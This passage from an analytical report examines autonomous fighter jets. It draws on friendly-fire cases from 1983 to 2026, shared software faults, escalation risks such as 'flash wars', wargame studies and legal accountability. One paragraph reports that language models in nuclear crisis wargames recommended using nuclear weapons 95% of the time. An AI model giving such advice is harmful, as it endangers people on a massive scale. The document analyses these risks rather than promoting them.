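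As with human approval of a machine's shots, a second check helps most when its mistakes are independent of the first check's mistakes. If two such classifiers are each 99% accurate and make independent mistakes, about 99% of the peacetime alarms they agree on are correct. Their mistakes won't be independent if both rely on the same broken component.

### When pilots could see the target

On 14 April 1994 two American F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. Captain Eric Wickson, who led the pair, had mistaken them for Iraqi Hinds, a Soviet-designed attack helicopter. As GAO describes it, almost every method of identification failed:

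- **Flight schedule.** The day's orders listed the Black Hawks' flights "as required", without times, and the F-15 pilots did not know they were there.
- **IFF.** The helicopters were sending one wrong code, as other Black Hawk crews routinely did. However, an Air Force analysis found that the F-15s should have received a reply to some of their queries anyway. Nobody established why they did not.
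- **Controllers.** The crew of an AWACS radar aircraft knew that Black Hawks had entered the area, and the aircraft was receiving friendly replies from them. The F-15 pilots twice reported unknown contacts, but the controllers did not tell them about the helicopters.
- **Visual inspection.** Each pilot made one pass. Wickson looked for three to four seconds and his wingman, Lieutenant Colonel Randy May, for two to three seconds from farther away. Neither was likely to see the markings, and neither recognised the difference between a Black Hawk carrying fuel tanks and a Hind carrying weapons.

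The pilots had plenty of reason for doubt. Wickson said that day that his first encrypted query had received a friendly reply. He later testified that the reply had lasted only a second and called it an anomaly. He saw no Iraqi flag and no hostile behaviour. When he asked May to confirm that the helicopters were Hinds, May answered "Tally two", which he later said meant only that he could see two helicopters. An officer aboard the AWACS had the authority to stop the attack and was worried about an Iraqi trap, but he didn't expect the pilots to fire so soon.

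No one acted on any of this. The mission director said the helicopters were so slow that the F-15s could have flown back to Turkey, refuelled and still caught them. The task force commander suspected that the F-15 pilots had rushed because of their rivalry with F-16 pilots, who had scored the operation's only victory and had two aircraft due to arrive 10 to 15 minutes later. May told GAO that they should have made another pass, but that he was comfortable with the decision at the time.

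Software could have handled the brief reply better. As an invented example, suppose Wickson had thought there was a 90% chance that the helicopters were Iraqi, and that friendly aircraft give such a reply 30 times as often as hostile ones. The reply should have lowered that chance to about 23%. A program that used every piece of evidence would at least have had a reason to wait. It might have done no better than the pilots on the visual pass if its training pictures didn't include Black Hawks with fuel tanks.

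Investigators examined the conduct of 14 officers, and eight of them faced charges. May was charged with negligent homicide and dereliction of duty. The officer who reviewed his case recommended dropping the charges because Wickson had probably announced the attack before May answered, which would have relieved May of the duty to identify the helicopters himself. The Air Force dropped them, and also dismissed dereliction charges against two senior officials. Of five officers charged over their work on the AWACS, only Captain Jim Wang, the senior director, went before a court-martial, which acquitted him. Wickson was never charged, but both pilots received letters of reprimand, and in 1995 the Air Force's chief of staff disqualified them from flying duties for three years.

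Gennadi Osipovich, the Soviet pilot who shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007 in 1983, had a better view of his target. *Army of None*, Paul Scharre's book on autonomous weapons, dates the attack to 1 September, when the airliner was flying from Alaska to Seoul. Soviet commanders thought it was probably an American reconnaissance aircraft. Osipovich told his controllers that its navigation lights were on. He later said he had realised from its windows that it was a civilian type, but had not told the controllers, who had not asked. He also reasoned that a military crew could be using such an aircraft.

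In transcripts that Russia later released, one general on the ground also had doubts and said that they should find out whether the aircraft was civilian. Another dismissed the idea because the aircraft had flown over the Kamchatka peninsula and had not identified itself. An onboard camera and a decent classifier could probably have recognised a Boeing 747 with its lights on. But Osipovich had recognised a civilian type himself, so better recognition would have saved the airliner only if it had led somebody to cancel the order. A fixed rule against firing on airliners might have saved it, unless the same commanders could have switched the rule off.

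Much less is known about the most recent case. On 2 March 2026, during the US war with Iran, three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait, and all six crew members survived. The first official account, CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), blamed Kuwaiti air defences. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* then reported that at least one crewed Kuwaiti fighter was probably responsible. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* adds that a Kuwaiti fighter may have launched several missiles.

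In June, three men who said they were Iranian pilots claimed on state television that their attack on a US base in Kuwait had caused the confusion (Binnie, 2026, *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns*). They had an obvious motive to take credit. No account of what the Kuwaiti pilot saw and asked has been published, so nobody outside the investigation can say whether he had doubts. If he was the shooter, this is the case in which recognising the aircraft type would have helped most, because Iran has no F-15s and a correct identification should have ruled out an Iranian aircraft.

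### When crews trusted the system

The Patriot, an American ground-based missile battery, shot down two allied aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The first was a British Tornado returning to Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains how a bomber with two men aboard came to look like a missile:

1. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. Its crew knew the procedure for flying without IFF but had no reason to use it.
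2. The Patriot's computer held a very broad description of anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. It covered models from all over the world instead of the ones Iraq might have had.
3. As the Tornado began its descent, its flight path fitted that description. The battery's screen showed a missile coming straight at the crew.
4. The battery queried the aircraft and got no reply. Its encrypted IFF worked, but nobody had loaded the simpler codes that all coalition aircraft used.
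5. The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired. Both airmen died.

Nobody in the battery is known to have doubted the symbol on the screen. The crew had been trained to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, with little time spent on false alarms. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they relied on a radio link to a neighbouring battery and had a poor picture of the airspace. FlightGlobal reports that they were monitoring up to 50 tracks.

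The British inquiry thought that if the crew had held their fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. This is the best evidence in any of these cases for Arkin's argument. The crew fired because they believed a missile was about to hit them, and an uncrewed battery could have waited a little longer without risking anyone inside it. But a fully automatic battery with the same broad description and an instruction to fire at once would also have shot the Tornado down. The American inquiry found no negligence, and nobody faced charges or discipline, according to the American Forces Press Service (2004).

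*Patriot Wars*, by Hawley (2017), a US Army psychologist who worked on the Patriot for more than 35 years, describes how commanders responded after the Tornado was shot down. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that someone would take a second look before any missile was fired. When radar interference later produced a false ballistic missile track, the officer in charge of several batteries wanted to prepare to fire and ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Because the system was in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired at once, and the missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

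The officer either didn't know about the automatic setting or forgot it under pressure. The safeguard gave people time to think, but the order that ended the pause was in effect an order to shoot. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not stopping the missile in flight. Hawley thought that was unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

Hawley counts 11 Patriot engagements in that war, including these two mistakes. That is an error rate of 18%, but with so few engagements the underlying rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 2% to 52%. He calls the Patriot's rules "brittle", meaning they handle unusual or ambiguous situations badly. He had warned the Army about automatic mode in the early 1990s. *Machine Failing* (2024) cites the 2003 shoot-downs as evidence that flaws in how armed forces develop and buy software contribute to accidents.

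These cases weaken the idea that a person in the loop will catch a machine's errors. According to a Breaking Defense article on the "illusion of human judgment", Hawley wrote that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated. More training is only a partial remedy, because interface design can lead even highly trained pilots to trust automation too much, as CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* concludes. A general asked Hawley how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Software has an advantage here because its performance doesn't decline from boredom.

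In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at US Navy F/A-18s that were returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed a jet just after its two crew members ejected. The second missed by one or two aircraft lengths. The ship's crew mistook the jets for anti-ship missiles launched by Yemen's Houthi movement, which had just attacked the strike group.

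The Gettysburg's IFF was faulty. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the watch had recently changed and the new operators did not know about the fault. They saw the returning jets as unknown contacts, although "multiple data points" indicated that they were friendly. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that the data link that shared aircraft positions was unreliable, a landing helicopter had forced the ship to reduce its radar coverage, and the radar aircraft overhead had trouble with its own radar.

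Several people had doubts. The captain had been surprised to learn earlier that evening that strike aircraft would help defend the ships, and had called his superiors about it, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). At about the time of the launches, the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly tracks where the ship had reported a missile. Then someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The carrier group's battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. The Gettysburg also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it. The published accounts do not explain why, so it is unclear whether anyone's doubt was the reason.

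The Navy's investigators judged the captain's decision "neither responsible nor prudent", and the Navy relieved him of command in January 2025. In a public statement quoted by Janes, the Navy also blamed a "lack of forceful backup", meaning that nobody challenged him firmly enough.

A program given the same data might well have fired too. But engineers could design it to monitor its own instruments in a way that this crew did not. If only eight of 20 aircraft known to be friendly reply to a ship's queries, a program can calculate that a failure to reply is now poor evidence that an aircraft is hostile. It can also report this at every change of watch. This would not have saved the Tornado, because the fault affected only that aircraft and could not be detected from outside.

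### The same mistake in every aircraft

Pilots tend to make errors independently, but identical programs that receive the same data make the same errors. Suppose that 200 fighters each meet an airliner with an unusual radar echo. If each pilot independently has a 1% chance of shooting it down, the average result is two wrongful shoot-downs, and after the first one commanders can warn everybody else. Now suppose that 200 uncrewed jets run the same software, and there is a 1% chance that it mistakes this kind of echo for a bomber's. The average is still two, but there is a 99% chance of no shoot-downs and a 1% chance of 200, or fewer if someone notices in time to ground the fleet.

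Testing only ten of the jets would not show how often the fleet will fail in this way, because it would amount to repeating one test ten times. Testers would need to vary the aircraft and the conditions.

Shared faults already exist in crewed forces. After the Gettysburg incident, Navy officials found that the problem with the ship's IFF software affected other warships too, and TWZ reports that the service has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in the ships' combat system. Common software also has an advantage, since engineers can correct a fault everywhere with an update, which they can't do for a pilot's tendency to rush.

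People can repeat their errors too. The Gettysburg's crew fired on a second friendly jet soon after the first, and one Kuwaiti pilot may have shot down three friendly jets. But those errors were confined to one ship and perhaps one aircraft.

### Recognising a type and judging intent

Identification covers at least three questions: what type of aircraft it is, whose it is, and what its pilot is about to do. A program could answer the first perfectly and still get the others wrong. Russia and Ukraine both fly the Su-27, so recognising the type is not enough to tell which side an aircraft belongs to. In 1989, knowing that two aircraft were Libyan MiG-23s did not establish whether they were about to attack.

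Recent research on "intent" can make these questions hard to tell apart. *Intent-Context Synergy Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous UAV Decision-Making in Air Combat* (Fu and Yang, 2026) simulates a reconnaissance drone trying to slip past five hostile drones in an area 10 kilometres square. Its "intent prediction module" forecasts an enemy's next position and heading from its recent positions, speeds and headings. Fu and Yang report that the forecasts were 80.2% accurate but do not define what counts as accurate.

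The forecasts seem to help the drone stay hidden. Enemies detected it an average of 0.24 times per flight with forecasts and 1.15 times without. It also reached its target in 88% of flights with forecasts and 80% without, but each version flew only 50 times, so that difference could easily be chance.

None of this is evidence about judging hostile intent. The enemy drones were identified to the program from the start, and they followed simple rules, so they were easier to predict than a pilot trying to deceive. Predicting where an aircraft will be in the next moment helps in avoiding it or aiming at it. An airliner on a steady course is one of the easiest aircraft to predict, but predicting its position doesn't help in deciding whether to shoot it.

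Training and testing a program to recognise aircraft types is relatively easy because engineers can record a known aircraft from many angles and check every answer. But a classifier that must choose from a fixed list will give an unfamiliar aircraft one of the names on it, sometimes with high confidence. Designers can add an "unknown" answer, but they must then decide how unfamiliar an aircraft has to look before the program gives that answer. Performance can also fall when a familiar aircraft carries new equipment or the weather differs from the training data.

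An enemy will create such conditions deliberately. The American MALD decoy, for example, is a small, cheap vehicle that imitates the radar echoes of larger aircraft. A jet that mistakes one for a bomber and fires wastes a missile and may give away its own position. Making a bomber look like an airliner is worse for civilians, because an air force that has been fooled once may begin to distrust real airliners. Adding an infrared camera makes both tricks harder, since the enemy has to fool the camera as well as the radar.

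Engineers would struggle to collect correct answers for training a program to recognise hostile intent. If an aircraft was shot down, no one can observe whether it would have attacked, and if it turned away, it may have been harmless or its pilot may have changed plans. Engineers could use the judgement of experienced officers instead, but the program would then learn those officers' mistakes. The crew that shot down Iran Air 655 in 1988 would at first have labelled it an attacker. A program trained this way could score 99% on a test and still be wrong in the same cases as the officers who supplied the answers.

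Surrender and distress are even harder to recognise because they are rare and have few fixed signals. A pilot who wants to surrender might say so on an emergency radio frequency, lower the landing gear or rock the wings. A damaged fighter might fly slowly towards the nearest runway with its radio and transponder dead, which could make it look like an intruder. A program can easily detect the civil transponder code for an emergency, but the code alone doesn't show whether the emergency is real.

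An air force could program its uncrewed jets to hold fire and call a supervisor whenever they detect a signal of surrender. This would do little harm on a peacetime patrol. In a war, some enemy pilots would probably learn to send the signal whenever they were losing. Pretending to surrender in order to attack is a war crime, but commanders who expected it might remove the rule, and the jets would then fire on pilots who were really surrendering.

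## Whether the absence of hesitation makes escalation more likely

A mistaken shot in peacetime can start a war that neither government wanted. Uncrewed fighters could make this more likely, because machines can react to each other before anyone has time to discover the mistake. They could also make it less likely, because frightened people sometimes shoot first to avoid being shot. Most of the available evidence is about what happens afterwards. Governments seem less inclined to retaliate when they lose an aircraft with nobody aboard.

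### When machines react to each other

Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, describe what could happen if two countries' autonomous weapons faced each other in a crisis. Each side's software would have to react to signs of an attack within a split second, so a false sign could set off a real battle. Paul Scharre, the author of *Army of None*, calls this a "flash war". In an interception it might go like this:

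1. Two uncrewed jets from rival countries patrol on either side of a disputed line, 30 kilometres apart.
2. A faulty sensor makes the first jet turn towards the second.
3. The second jet's software classes the turn as preparation for an attack. The jet turns to face the first and locks on with its radar.
4. The first jet detects the lock. Its rules class this as hostile intent, so it fires.
5. The second jet detects the launch and fires back before the missile arrives. It also sends the track, now labelled hostile, to the rest of its patrol, and they fire too.

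Everything except the faulty sensor worked as its designers intended. A missile that averages 1,000 metres a second covers 30 kilometres in 30 seconds. A supervisor might have had time to stop the first shot, but the two governments could not have found the fault and explained it to each other in that time.

Altmann and Sauer's examples of false signs include sunlight that looks like a rocket flame, a sudden move by the other side and a simple malfunction. They add that nobody can test an encounter between rival systems beforehand, and rivals are indeed unlikely to share the software that a test would require.

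Some analysts compare the danger of escalation between autonomous aircraft to runaway pricing by computers. In 2011 two sellers' pricing programs reacted to each other until an out-of-print biology textbook cost $23.7 million on Amazon. Automated trading also played an essential part in the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices collapsed until circuit breakers suspended trading. Stock exchanges can halt trading for everyone, but no authority can impose a pause on two hostile air forces. During the Cold War, people who received false warnings of a nuclear attack usually had at least ten minutes to check them.

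Comparing autonomous air combat to automated trading exaggerates how fast an air battle can spread. A trading program can act thousands of times a second, while a jet needs several seconds to turn and carries only a few missiles. Once the missiles are gone, a wider war requires somebody to send more aircraft or attack a base, which governments can still refuse to do. The danger is greater if governments have set other weapons to join in automatically, or if the first battle threatens something they consider vital, such as their nuclear forces.

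How strongly each side responds matters as much as how quickly. If each shot leads to half a shot in reply on average, a false alarm produces about two shots in total before the exchange ends. If each shot leads to two more, four rounds of replies bring the total to 31. At ten seconds a round, that would take 40 seconds.

### When fear causes the first shot

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), the economist Thomas Schelling examined how two sides that would both prefer peace could still end up fighting. In his example, an armed householder goes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Neither wants to shoot, but each may do so because he thinks the other is about to.

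Two frightened pilots could get into the same position:

1. An unknown fighter turns towards a patrolling pilot, who locks on with his radar in case he has to defend himself.
2. A warning sounds in the other cockpit, and the second pilot thinks the first may be about to fire.
3. The first pilot realises that the lock may have frightened the second, which makes a shot from him more likely.
4. Both would rather go home, but turning away would expose them to a missile.
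5. One of them fires.

If the first fighter were an uncrewed jet with orders to wait, it could skip the radar lock or turn away, even at the risk of being hit. The other pilot would then have less to fear.

The version in Schelling (1980) puts numbers on this. Avoiding a war is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack is worth h, suffering one is worth −h, and attacking at the same moment is worth 0. Suppose there is a probability P that the other side will attack regardless of what you do. Waiting is then worth (1 − P) − Ph and attacking is worth (1 − P)h, so waiting is better when

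P < 1 − h.

With h at 0.5, you should wait as long as the chance of an attack is below 50%. If being surprised costs d instead of h, the condition becomes

P < (1 − h) / (1 − h + d).

If taking the pilot out of the jet cuts d from 0.5 to 0.05, the limit rises from 50% to about 91%. The side with the uncrewed jet can then wait in far more dangerous situations.

But the pilot facing that jet may become readier to shoot. Shooting down a machine is less likely to start a war, so he might value a successful surprise attack on it at 0.8 instead of 0.5. If he still values his own death at −0.5, his limit falls from 50% to about 29%. Removing one pilot can therefore make that pilot's side slower to shoot while making the other side quicker.

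Schelling also found that fear does not spiral between two people who calculate in this way and know each other's numbers. Either one of them has enough reason to attack from the start, or both wait. To get a spiral, he had to assume that fear makes people more likely to shoot even when they would prefer not to.

In a simple model of this spiral, each pilot's chance of firing is 5% plus 0.9 times the other's, so both chances rise to 50%. If an uncrewed jet replaces one pilot and its chance of firing stays at 5% because it doesn't react to the other side's nerves, the spiral stops. The remaining pilot's chance is then only 5% + 0.9 × 5%, or 9.5%.

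But a machine can react much like a nervous person without feeling anything. Schelling's example is a warning system that may mistake an attacking aircraft for a seagull, or the reverse. When its owners think an attack is more likely, they have reason to set it to raise the alarm on less evidence. This makes a false alarm more likely, which gives the other side reason to do the same with its own system. He calls such a system the "rational, mechanical counterpart" of the householder's nervousness.

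An air force that lowered its jets' firing thresholds whenever tension rose would recreate the spiral. The people who set those thresholds also have plenty to fear. *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), from the American defence think tank CNAS, notes that Chinese missiles would be more effective if they caught enemy aircraft on the ground. A commander with forty uncrewed jets parked at one base could therefore feel pressure to attack early, even with no pilot at risk.

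The two mechanisms can occur together or separately. Designers could build a jet that dodges instantly but waits for strong evidence before it fires, or one that shoots back at the first warning. Both would act quickly and without fear, so the risk of escalation would depend largely on the reward settings and fixed limits their designers chose.

### What the wargames found

In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, studied how military planners respond after losing an aircraft. He recruited 28 people with military experience and randomly assigned them to seven teams. Each team had 30 minutes to advise a senior commander on how to respond.

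In the scenario, a fictional country called Katunia shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over a neighbouring US ally. Three teams were told it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people aboard had died. The other four teams were told it was a Predator drone. Everything else was the same.

All three teams that had lost a crew recommended military strikes, and none of the four drone teams did. If the type of aircraft made no difference and three of the seven teams were going to recommend strikes anyway, the chance that those three would be exactly the teams that had lost a crew would be 1 in 35. Although the experiment was small, this is fairly good evidence that the type of aircraft affected the recommendations.

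The discussions suggest why the teams differed. People who had lost a drone joked about it, and one team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator." Members of the other teams talked about recovering the bodies and imposing consequences for shooting down Americans. But most of the discussion in both groups was about preventing further attacks, so anger was only part of the explanation.

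Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 US military officers about a similar incident. On average they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had been rescued. Officers therefore seem to treat an attack on a person as more serious whether or not the person dies.

The drone teams did respond to their loss. One threatened economic sanctions, planned to escort future drone flights with fighters, and threatened to use force if Katunia attacked again. If those fighters had pilots, the next encounter would put people in danger and could be harder to contain.

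The games did not test how a machine decides to fire. The drone was a remotely piloted surveillance aircraft, and a ground-based missile shot it down. The players were military planners, and a president might be more cautious or more worried about public opinion. The MC-12 also cost about four times as much as the Predator, though the teams that lost an MC-12 talked about its crew, not its price.

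The finding is even harder to apply when the uncrewed aircraft is the one that shoots. If an autonomous fighter kills a pilot, the pilot's country has lost a person and has as much reason to retaliate as it would after an attack by a crewed jet. It may also be angrier if it thinks that nobody on the other side risked their life.

RAND, an American research organisation, studied conflicts in which both sides use machines in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), an exploratory report that drew on a wargame with AI and autonomous systems. The speed of those systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. The researchers also concluded that crewed forces may deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones, and that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that the other side wants to de-escalate.

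This only weakly supports Altmann and Sauer's warning. Lin-Greenberg could compare matching games, but RAND's finding about speed lacks a comparison to the same crisis fought by crewed forces. In a wargame, people also have to decide how the imaginary machines behave, so the outcome partly reflects what they already expect.

Players in RAND's wargame changed how autonomous their systems were to show resolve. A real enemy might miss that signal, because a jet under remote control can look the same as one acting autonomously. If a government announced the change to make sure the enemy noticed, reversing it could be embarrassing.

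Recent studies have mostly used language models, which produce text. PJ Media's *Three Top AI Models in Simulated War Games Recommended Using Nukes* (2026) describes nuclear crisis games by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, in which the models recommended using nuclear weapons 95% of the time. That result is a good reason to be careful about using language models as crisis advisers, but the games did not test fighter software, which may have been trained without any text.

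Autonomous air combat could affect escalation indirectly, by leaving leaders less time to decide. Tong Zhao of Princeton University told reporters he doubts anyone is handing nuclear decisions to machines, but said planners may rely more on AI when they have very little time. If uncrewed jets could start and finish a battle within a minute, leaders might turn to an AI adviser to help them decide whether to retaliate.

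### What happened in real encounters

Two incidents in 2015 give some support to Lin-Greenberg's finding. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. The comparison is useful because both cases involved the same two countries, although Russia might have responded more harshly to the second shoot-down partly because it came so soon after the first.

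Iran's destruction of an American Global Hawk surveillance drone on 20 June 2019 is a less clear example. The aircraft cost about $130 million, far more than the drone in the wargame, and nobody was aboard. President Trump said a pilot would have made "a big, big difference". He also said he had called off strikes on Iran because the expected deaths would not have been proportionate to the loss of a drone. The United States responded with a cyberattack instead.

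The drone had no pilot aboard, which probably helped to prevent a wider conflict, as The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) argues. But American forces had been preparing an attack, so losing a drone was clearly enough to bring the two countries close to fighting. An Iranian commander said his forces could also have shot down a crewed American patrol aircraft nearby but chose not to. If that is true, the lack of a crew made Iran more willing to shoot the drone down, even though it also made the loss less provocative.

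In March 2023 Russian fighters intercepted an American MQ-9 Reaper drone over the Black Sea. According to the United States, they dumped fuel on it before one hit its propeller. The drone crashed in international waters. The United States protested and released a video of the encounter, but did not retaliate with force.

An earlier collision shows that governments can also hold back when people are involved. On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft near the island of Hainan, killing the Chinese pilot, Wang Wei. The damaged EP-3 made an emergency landing on the island, and China held its 24 crew members for 11 days. The two governments settled the dispute after the United States said it was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for landing without permission.

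If the American surveillance aircraft in the 2001 Hainan collision had been a drone, China would have had no crew to hold. But the Chinese pilot, Wang Wei, would still have been in danger, and his death was a large part of the crisis in China. Using an uncrewed aircraft protects people on the side that sends it, but the other side's pilots remain at risk unless their aircraft are uncrewed too.

The incident that most closely shows a pilot deciding to fire took place over the Black Sea on 29 September 2022, when two Russian Su-27 fighters met a British RC-135, an unarmed surveillance aircraft with a crew of up to 30. One of the Russian pilots released a missile. The British defence minister, Ben Wallace, told Parliament that it was released "in the vicinity" of the aircraft (Jennings, 2022). Russia blamed a technical malfunction, and Britain publicly accepted this.

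A year later, the BBC's *Rogue Russian pilot tried to shoot down RAF aircraft in 2022* (2023) gave a different account, based on three unnamed Western defence sources. The sources said a ground station had sent the pilots words to the effect of "you have the target". One pilot took this as permission to shoot and fired two missiles, the first of which missed. The other pilot did not think they had permission. Forces News reports that he swore at his wingman when the first missile was fired.

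If this account is accurate, the second pilot's judgement came too late to prevent the shot. The first pilot is also unlikely to have fired out of fear, because the RC-135 was unarmed. He seems to have misunderstood an order, and a program that required a specific coded command before firing would probably have waited.

The disagreement also shows an advantage of having two people, who can respond differently to the same message. Given that message, two uncrewed jets running the same software would both have fired or both have waited.

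Britain accepted the malfunction story, which may have made the incident easier to contain. Such an explanation would be more believable if the jet were uncrewed, because software can fail in this way. This could help two governments avoid escalation after an accident, but an attacker could also blame a software fault for a shot it had ordered.

These encounters provide little evidence about autonomous fighters. People controlled both American drones remotely, and neither fired at anyone. Governments also choose where to send drones and which aircraft to attack, so the difference in their responses may be partly due to the circumstances of each encounter.

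### Starting, firing and retaliating

People who disagree about uncrewed aircraft and escalation are often talking about different decisions. A government first decides whether to send an aircraft into a dangerous area. A person or a program then decides whether to fire. If an aircraft is lost, its government decides whether to retaliate.

Uncrewed aircraft probably make governments more willing to begin encounters. Lin-Greenberg cites research in which American presidents, security officials and the public were more willing to support sending drones than crewed aircraft. According to MIT SHASS's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, he argues in a later book that drones "create new rungs on the escalation ladder", meaning actions more forceful than a protest but less dangerous than an attack on people.

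The effect on firing is much less certain. An uncrewed jet may be able to wait longer before firing, but the other side may be more willing to shoot at it. In a separate wargame, Lin-Greenberg found evidence that leaders attack drones more readily when they expect little retaliation.

The expected number of retaliatory attacks is the number of encounters, times the chance of a shoot-down in each, times the chance that a shoot-down leads to retaliation. With invented numbers:

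| Patrols | Encounters a year | Chance of a shoot-down | Chance of retaliation | Expected retaliatory attacks a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed | 100 | 1% | 50% | 0.5 |
| Uncrewed | 200 | 1% | 10% | 0.2 |
| Uncrewed, more flights and readier shooting | 400 | 2% | 10% | 0.8 |

In the second row, uncrewed patrols make retaliation less common even though they double the number of encounters. In the third, they make retaliation more common, because the extra encounters and shots outweigh the milder response to each loss. An air force that wants less retaliation would have to resist flying many more patrols just because no pilot is at risk.

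Lin-Greenberg accepts that repeated attacks on drones could provoke a stronger response, especially from a country with a small fleet. A government that tolerates losing one drone may retaliate after losing ten in a month.

### Rules for encounters between uncrewed aircraft

CNAS proposes that the United States and China extend their existing rules for safe encounters to uncrewed aircraft and vessels. Both sides would set radio frequencies for contact with crewed aircraft and ships, avoid blinding each other's navigation and collision-avoidance sensors, and operate their uncrewed craft to minimise danger to others. They would also agree not to put nuclear weapons on these craft. Other ideas include keeping armed uncrewed craft out of certain areas and creating a signal to show that an owner has lost control of one.

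Such rules could prevent some of the misunderstandings that start a flash war. For instance, if a jet broadcast "control lost" after its sensor failed, the other side would have a reason not to treat its turn as an attack. But the other side would have to trust the signal, and an attacker could fake it to get closer.

The main weakness is that the most important facts are the hardest to check. Each side can observe where the other's aircraft fly, what lights they show and how they behave from day to day. CNAS concludes that neither side can readily verify whether an aircraft is acting on its own or what it will do if someone attacks it or comes too close. It also suggests that inspectors could sometimes see whether an aircraft is armed, but they can't see this in flight if the jet carries its missiles inside.

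Earlier agreements have a mixed record. A 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on incidents at sea reduced the number and severity of collisions, but Soviet warships still deliberately bumped American ones in the 1980s. India and China had several agreements to limit tension on their border, but their troops fought there in 2020. The agreements may have reduced the deaths, because the soldiers used fists and clubs instead of guns.

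CNAS also says an agreement probably would not have prevented the collision with the MQ-9. Rules help when both sides want to avoid an incident, but the Russian pilots were deliberately interfering with the drone. Either side could suspend most of the proposed measures at any time, so they might disappear in a crisis, when they were most needed. A violation could even make matters worse if the other side took it as a reason to respond more forcefully.

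Altmann and Sauer would prefer a ban on autonomous weapons. They consider a narrower agreement that would keep such weapons away from each other and from nuclear forces, but doubt that any country able to build them would give up so much. They suggest enforcing a ban by fitting each weapon with a "glass box" that records its sensor data and its exchanges with human operators. An international body could examine the records after a suspected violation. These inspections might discourage cheating, but they could not stop a battle that lasted less than a minute.

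A country can adopt some of these measures without waiting for its rivals. Breaking Defense (2024) reports that experts in a tabletop exercise run by CNAS and Stanford's Hoover Institution thought this would be worthwhile even if China refused to agree or broke its promises. Schelling's reasoning supports this view, because in the example of the two nervous pilots, most of the spiral was prevented if just one side did not react.

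Schelling also argues that a country can benefit from making its own surprise attack less likely to succeed, if its rival can see that it has done so. He compares this to two business partners who distrust each other and keep separate padlocks on their vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him. An air force might similarly make its uncrewed jets broadcast their positions on peacetime patrols and stay far enough away that the other side would have time to react to a missile.

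A rival may take advantage of such restraint. CNAS warns that a rival might provoke an uncrewed aircraft to learn how its software responds. If the jet always turns away, the rival can drive it out of an area without firing. If it always shoots back when attacked, the rival can use a cheap drone to provoke a battle and then blame the other side for escalating it. Varying the jet's responses would make it harder to exploit, but also harder for an innocent pilot to predict.

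## Who answers for a wrongful shoot-down

If an uncrewed fighter shot down an airliner by mistake, courts would probably convict nobody, and the state that sent the jet might pay the families without admitting fault. Much the same happened after the crew of an American warship decided to fire on an Iranian airliner in 1988. Since there was little accountability when people made the decision, taking them out of it might remove less accountability than critics assume.

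### An airliner in closed airspace

Suppose two countries are at war. A commander sends an uncrewed jet to patrol a block of airspace closed to civil traffic and attack one type of enemy bomber. The jet may fire when its software rates a target at least 95% likely to be that type, and a supervisor has fifteen seconds to veto each shot. Lightning then knocks out an airliner's transponder and radio, and its pilots enter the block to avoid the storm. The software rates the aircraft 96% likely to be a bomber. The supervisor, who is watching three other jets, does not veto the shot, and 180 people die even though everyone has stayed within the approved limits.

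A prosecutor might start with the supervisor. An unlawful attack is a war crime only if someone commits it wilfully, which normally means with intent or recklessness, as the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof explains in *War Torts* (2016). The ICRC describes a reckless person as one who accepts that a result may happen without being certain of it. The Rome Statute, which created the International Criminal Court, generally sets a stricter test, under which the accused must mean to cause the result or know that it will follow in the ordinary course of events. The supervisor thought the aircraft was a bomber, and with an honest mistake of that kind, neither test would normally be met. The prosecution's case would be much stronger if the supervisor had seen a civil flight plan for the aircraft and let the jet fire anyway.

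The threshold for military discipline is lower. The ICRC treats failing to seek precise information as negligence that deserves at least disciplinary action. But a supervisor with fifteen seconds and three other jets to watch could fairly say there was no time to seek it.

The commander knew that the jet might make a mistake. If such patrols wrongly attack something once in 5,000 flights, the chance of at least one wrongful attack is about 63% over 5,000 patrols and 98% over 20,000. An official who approves the whole programme can be almost certain that it will eventually kill civilians. But the same is true of most bombing campaigns, so this general knowledge probably would not be enough to convict anyone. Prosecutors would have a better chance if the commander had ignored a test report showing that the software confused airliners with bombers in storms.

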